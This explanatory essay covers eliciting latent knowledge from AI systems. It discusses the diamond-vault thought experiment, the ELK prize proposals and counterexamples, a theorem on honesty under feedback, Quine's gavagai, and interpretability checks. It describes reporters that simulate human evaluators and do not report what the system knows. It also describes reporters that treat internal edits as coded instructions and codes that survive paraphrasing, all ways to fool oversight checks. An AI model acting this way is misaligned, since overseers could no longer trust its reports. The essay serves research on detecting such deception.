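Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computing time more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator can reuse that result, while a simulator has to infer the location from the footage. But the simulator could still be faster if the training questions require only easy inferences and the translator has to read many of the predictor's 10¹³ variables.

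Another idea is to penalise a reporter for depending on the finished footage, since the predictor should compute what happens to the diamond earlier. But suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, though the theft is still undecided. A reporter trained with this penalty could answer "yes" at this point.

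These are possible failures, not predictions about real networks. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training shapes a model, so they reject a proposal if they find a single plausible counterexample. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. A hospital could reasonably accept a method that fails only in far-fetched cases, but it would need evidence that its own case isn't one of them.

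### Proposals and counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, invited others to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. A proposal could win by overcoming the counterexamples already published, and the organisers then described new ones.

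One winner proposed that a reporter's answers should change gradually as the predictor's activations change, so one could penalise sudden jumps. For example, a thief might put up the screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the tenth attempt is quick enough to fall between two frames. A direct translator answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty fails if the predictor stores its account in something like sentences, because inserting "not" would barely change the activations but greatly change what they represent, and the direct translator's answers would jump too.

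Others proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. For a simple predictor, direct translation may be the simplest policy, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may at some point acquire a second, fundamentally different way of representing the world. A translator for this new representation could be more complex than a human simulator. The reporter might then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest, depending on how the predictor stores it.

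A third family of proposals trains the reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to simulate an evaluator who is slightly more careful than any in the training set but still fails to detect some tricks. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) develops a related idea, conditioning a language model on a range of levels of oversight during training so that people can later ask for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered marking each judgement with its level of care and warned that a model may behave badly when given a level that could never have occurred in training. An ideal evaluator's level of care could never have occurred in training, so a convincing test would need questions whose answers the researchers know but none of the training evaluators could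 have worked out.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the system itself considers it the most probable. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every alternative *y*′,

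where *o* is what the system observes and Pr is the probability according to its own model of the world. If that model gives an 80% probability that the diamond is in the vault, "yes" is honest even if the diamond has gone.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable system with enough information are also the truthful ones. This seems to support rewarding correct answers, but doing so can train a system to simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern that a system can learn, every system that performs optimally under this feedback simulates the evaluator. Training may also produce a simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of pieces of code as working or faulty. A model could learn to predict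 either whether code works or whether the engineer would think it works, and these predictions would differ only when faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. It covers training that treats systems with equally good behaviour alike, so it may not apply to a method that favours some internal computations over others. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover networks with concepts that people lack, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's model of the world.

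### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even complete knowledge of people's behaviour does not settle how to translate their words. *Does Meaning Evolve?* retells his example. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses that it means "there is a rabbit" and checks this whenever the word comes up again. But "gavagai" could also refer to a stage in a rabbit's life or to an undetached part of a rabbit, as *Concept Alignment* (2024) explains. The same behaviour would fit these translations, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit stages and rabbit parts.

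The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. But that requires a translation of "same", and someone who thinks "gavagai" means "rabbit part" can translate the word for "same" as "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that linguists could write conflicting translation manuals that all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

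In Quine's puzzle, all the translations of "gavagai" are right on the same occasions, so someone who only wants to know whether there is a rabbit can use any of them. By contrast, the two reporters disagree about whether the diamond is there, and someone could settle the matter by walking into the vault. The same distinction applies to the classifier. Translating a pattern as "fused glands" or as "glands with no gap between them" makes little difference. But it matters a great deal whether the pattern represents "fused glands" or "what a pathologist would call fused glands", because the two differ on slides that mislead pathologists.

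### From activations to beliefs and goals

Quine's linguist could observe only behaviour, but an engineer can read and alter every activation in a model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the same contrast through later philosophy. Like Quine, Davidson restricted the interpreter to behaviour. In 1974 David Lewis replied to Davidson by imagining an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Nobody knows that much about a person. For an AI system, Chalmers proposes to start from the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings, and we can know nearly all of these.

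Chalmers argues that finding concepts is not enough. If "thief" and "diamond" are both active, the predictor may represent that a thief will take the diamond or that no thief will. It also matters whether the system treats a theft as likely or as a goal. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and the like propositional attitudes, because they are attitudes to a proposition, such as that the diamond has gone. Chalmers would like a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they arise. For the vault, it might read:

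- Judgement (probability 0.9): a screen hides the pedestal.
- Goal: the camera shows a diamond.

These entries would reveal a deception that can't be seen in the footage. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers uses the terms broadly enough that even a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

Something still has to make an entry in the log correct. Most theories of what mental states represent rely on one or both of the principles behind Harding's first two conditions: information (what a state correlates with) and use (what it causes). For instance, researchers found that certain activations in the Othello network correlated with a black piece on a particular square. When they changed these to the pattern for a white piece, the network's moves then suited a white piece there. Chalmers thinks this is stronger evidence of what the activations represent than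 the correlation alone.

The use principle could also help with the vault. Suppose a state seems to record where the diamond is, and the screen will later tear. If an engineer changes the state from "gone" to "present" and runs the predictor again, the predicted footage after the tear should show a diamond on the pedestal instead of an empty pedestal. Changing a state that recorded only what people believe before the tear should not have this effect. An engineer who looked only at the reporter's answers could not make this comparison.

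Even so, one successful intervention doesn't establish a belief. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited the language model GPT-J to say that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not continue the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower had moved would presumably get both right. Most current methods also test only propositions that someone has thought of in advance, so they would miss a trick that nobody had imagined.

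No one has a complete theory of what internal states represent, either. Chalmers notes that explaining representation by the information a state carries works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while explaining it by how the state is used often leaves several interpretations open. An engineer who can read a model's internals therefore has much more evidence than Quine's linguist had, but perhaps not enough to choose between "diamond" and "undetached diamond parts". That difference doesn't matter to the owner of the vault, who only needs to know whether the diamond is still there.

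### Making every answer come out true

The extra evidence is worth little if there are no limits on how a translator may connect words with internal states. Logicians evaluate a sentence relative to an interpretation, which specifies what each word stands for. Suppose that the diamond is inside the vault and the thief is outside, and that people have given two answers: "The diamond is in the vault" and "The thief is not in the vault." Both are true under the ordinary interpretation, but they are also true if "diamond" stands for the thief, "thief" for the diamond, and "in" for "outside". The answers then mean that the thief is outside the vault and that the diamond is not outside it.

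A new case can expose this scrambled dictionary. If the thief has carried off the diamond, both are outside the vault. People will answer that the diamond is not in the vault, but the scrambled dictionary makes "The diamond is in the vault" true. More data can therefore rule out many fixed dictionaries, but not a translator that makes up a new dictionary for each case. Such a translator works out what a person would answer, then finds an interpretation that makes the answer true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that such an interpretation exists for any consistent set of sentences in standard logic, provided there are enough things for the words to stand for, and a large network has plenty of activation patterns that could fill that role.

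Such a translator could produce a dictionary to back up every answer, and we would learn no more about the vault from its answers than from a human simulator's. Sutter and colleagues exploited the same freedom when they fitted any algorithm to any network. Researchers should defend against it in a similar way, by requiring a single dictionary for all cases and checking that changing the pattern it assigns to "diamond" has the effects that moving a diamond would have. They could also train the translator on states whose meaning they have already established by experiment, instead of on answers about the vault. The translator might learn their mistakes, but it could no longer succeed easily by ignoring the network's structure.

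A translation can be correct even if what it says is false. If the predictor wrongly represents the diamond as safe, a correct translation of its state is "the diamond is safe". Finding out whether the diamond is safe is a separate task, and a translator whose output was always true of the vault would sometimes mistranslate the predictor's state.

### Who explains the explainer?

In *Explaining to humans*, a 2019 Conscious Entities post about Kim's interview, Peter Hankins points out that explaining one network with another could start a regress. If the explainer is produced by deep learning, nobody understands how it works, and the original worry returns. If a programmer writes it by hand, they apparently have to understand the network already. We could see over time whether the explainer picks out the systems that later fail, but Hankins regards such a record as provisional, since a sudden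 failure would still be possible. His point also applies to reporters and verbalizers, because they are networks themselves.

Hankins replies that Kim's method is meant only to identify systems that are definitely faulty, not to certify that others are sound. This breaks the regress in an important class of cases. If an explainer suggests that the classifier depends on the tint, the engineer can recolour some slides and run the classifier again. The result doesn't depend on how the explainer works, or even on whether it is usually right. If the explainer finds nothing wrong, though, the engineer has no comparable experiment to run.

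Conscious Entities also considers the opposite error, rejecting a system because it uses features that work well but look suspicious to us. Hankins thinks this is unlikely if we understand what seems to be going wrong. He is more concerned that legislators might require explainers for all systems and then consider the problem solved. The vault example adds to this concern, because an opaque explainer can expose a fault only if it reports one, and a human simulator would report none when the screen looked perfect.

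### Comparing four checks

Researchers have proposed or used four main checks on a translation. Each eliminates different mistakes.

| Check | Wrong translations it can rule out | Wrong translations that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on new cases | Those that fit only the training cases | A human simulator, wherever people judge correctly |
| Intervention | Those that name a state with no effect, or the wrong effect | One that detects the intervention and adapts its answers |
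| Reconstruction | Those that leave out much of the state | A private code, or false details that barely affect the copy |
| Agreement between translators | Those with mistakes peculiar to one translator | Any mistake that the translators share |

Prediction seems the most natural check, and some entrants in the prize round proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a person predict later footage. The Alignment Research Center replies that a human simulator would do this even better than a direct translator, because the simulator has access to all the predicted footage and can give whatever answer would lead a person to expect what the camera will show. A check is much more powerful when the tester knows something the footage doesn't reveal. Researchers set up such a test for verbalizers by training models to conceal a secret word. But a method that recovers a planted secret may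 not recover knowledge that a network acquired in ordinary training, where nobody has the correct answers to compare against.

Changing the predictor's internal state can expose a simple human simulator. If an engineer changes the predictor's record of the diamond but leaves the footage alone, a reporter that depends only on the footage will give the same answer as before. However, it is hard to know which state to change. One prize-winning proposal used the reporter to find it. The method makes the smallest change to the activations that reverses the reporter's answer, runs the rest of the predictor, and checks whether the other answers still make sense.

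In the organisers' counterexample, the reporter monitors one small part of the activations. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "answer as if the thief had taken the diamond", and gives consistent answers. Writing the code takes a smaller change than revising everything the predictor represents about the diamond, so the procedure would select the code. Engineers could make this harder by locating the state without the reporter's help, for instance by using staged thefts, and by examining what the predictor does after the change instead of what the reporter answers.

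Reconstruction requires a description to carry information, but the information need not be in the description's honest meaning. Paraphrasing can expose a code that depends on word choice, as it would have done with Anthropic's autoencoders. The Alignment Research Center describes a code that would survive paraphrasing. A reporter could invent answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon, and a second network could learn to decode them. People can exclude such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant questions open. Denamganaï's experiment showed that a false detail can survive even without a code, because it hardly affects the copy.

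Agreement helps most when translators make different mistakes. If three translators are each wrong in about 10% of cases, independently, all three are wrong in only 0.1% of cases (0.1³ = 0.001). If they all learned the same mistake from the same human labels, all three are wrong in 10% of cases. Ten human simulators, for example, would all report that the diamond was safe behind the screen. An engineer should therefore compare methods that differ as much as possible, such as a verbalizer trained on text and a probe trained on staged thefts.

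Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare models instead of translators. Their algorithm estimates whether two models share an interpretation without requiring anyone to describe it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and they acknowledge that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. If a large model shared an interpretation with a small, well-understood one, researchers could apply the small model's explanation to the large one. But a match between two unexplained classifiers would not show whether both relied on glands or both on the tint.

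The doctor has an advantage over the owners of the vault because she can often get more evidence about the same tissue. Suppose she wants to know whether the classifier's pattern represents fused glands or only glands that look fused to a pathologist. Either is possible, since pathologists labelled the training slides. The laboratory can cut further slices through the glands to show whether they join. If the pattern is active when they do, and not when they only look joined on the first slide, that supports the translation "fused glands", because a pattern that simulated the pathologist would be active in the second case too. When no other method can detect the property, both readings remain possible.
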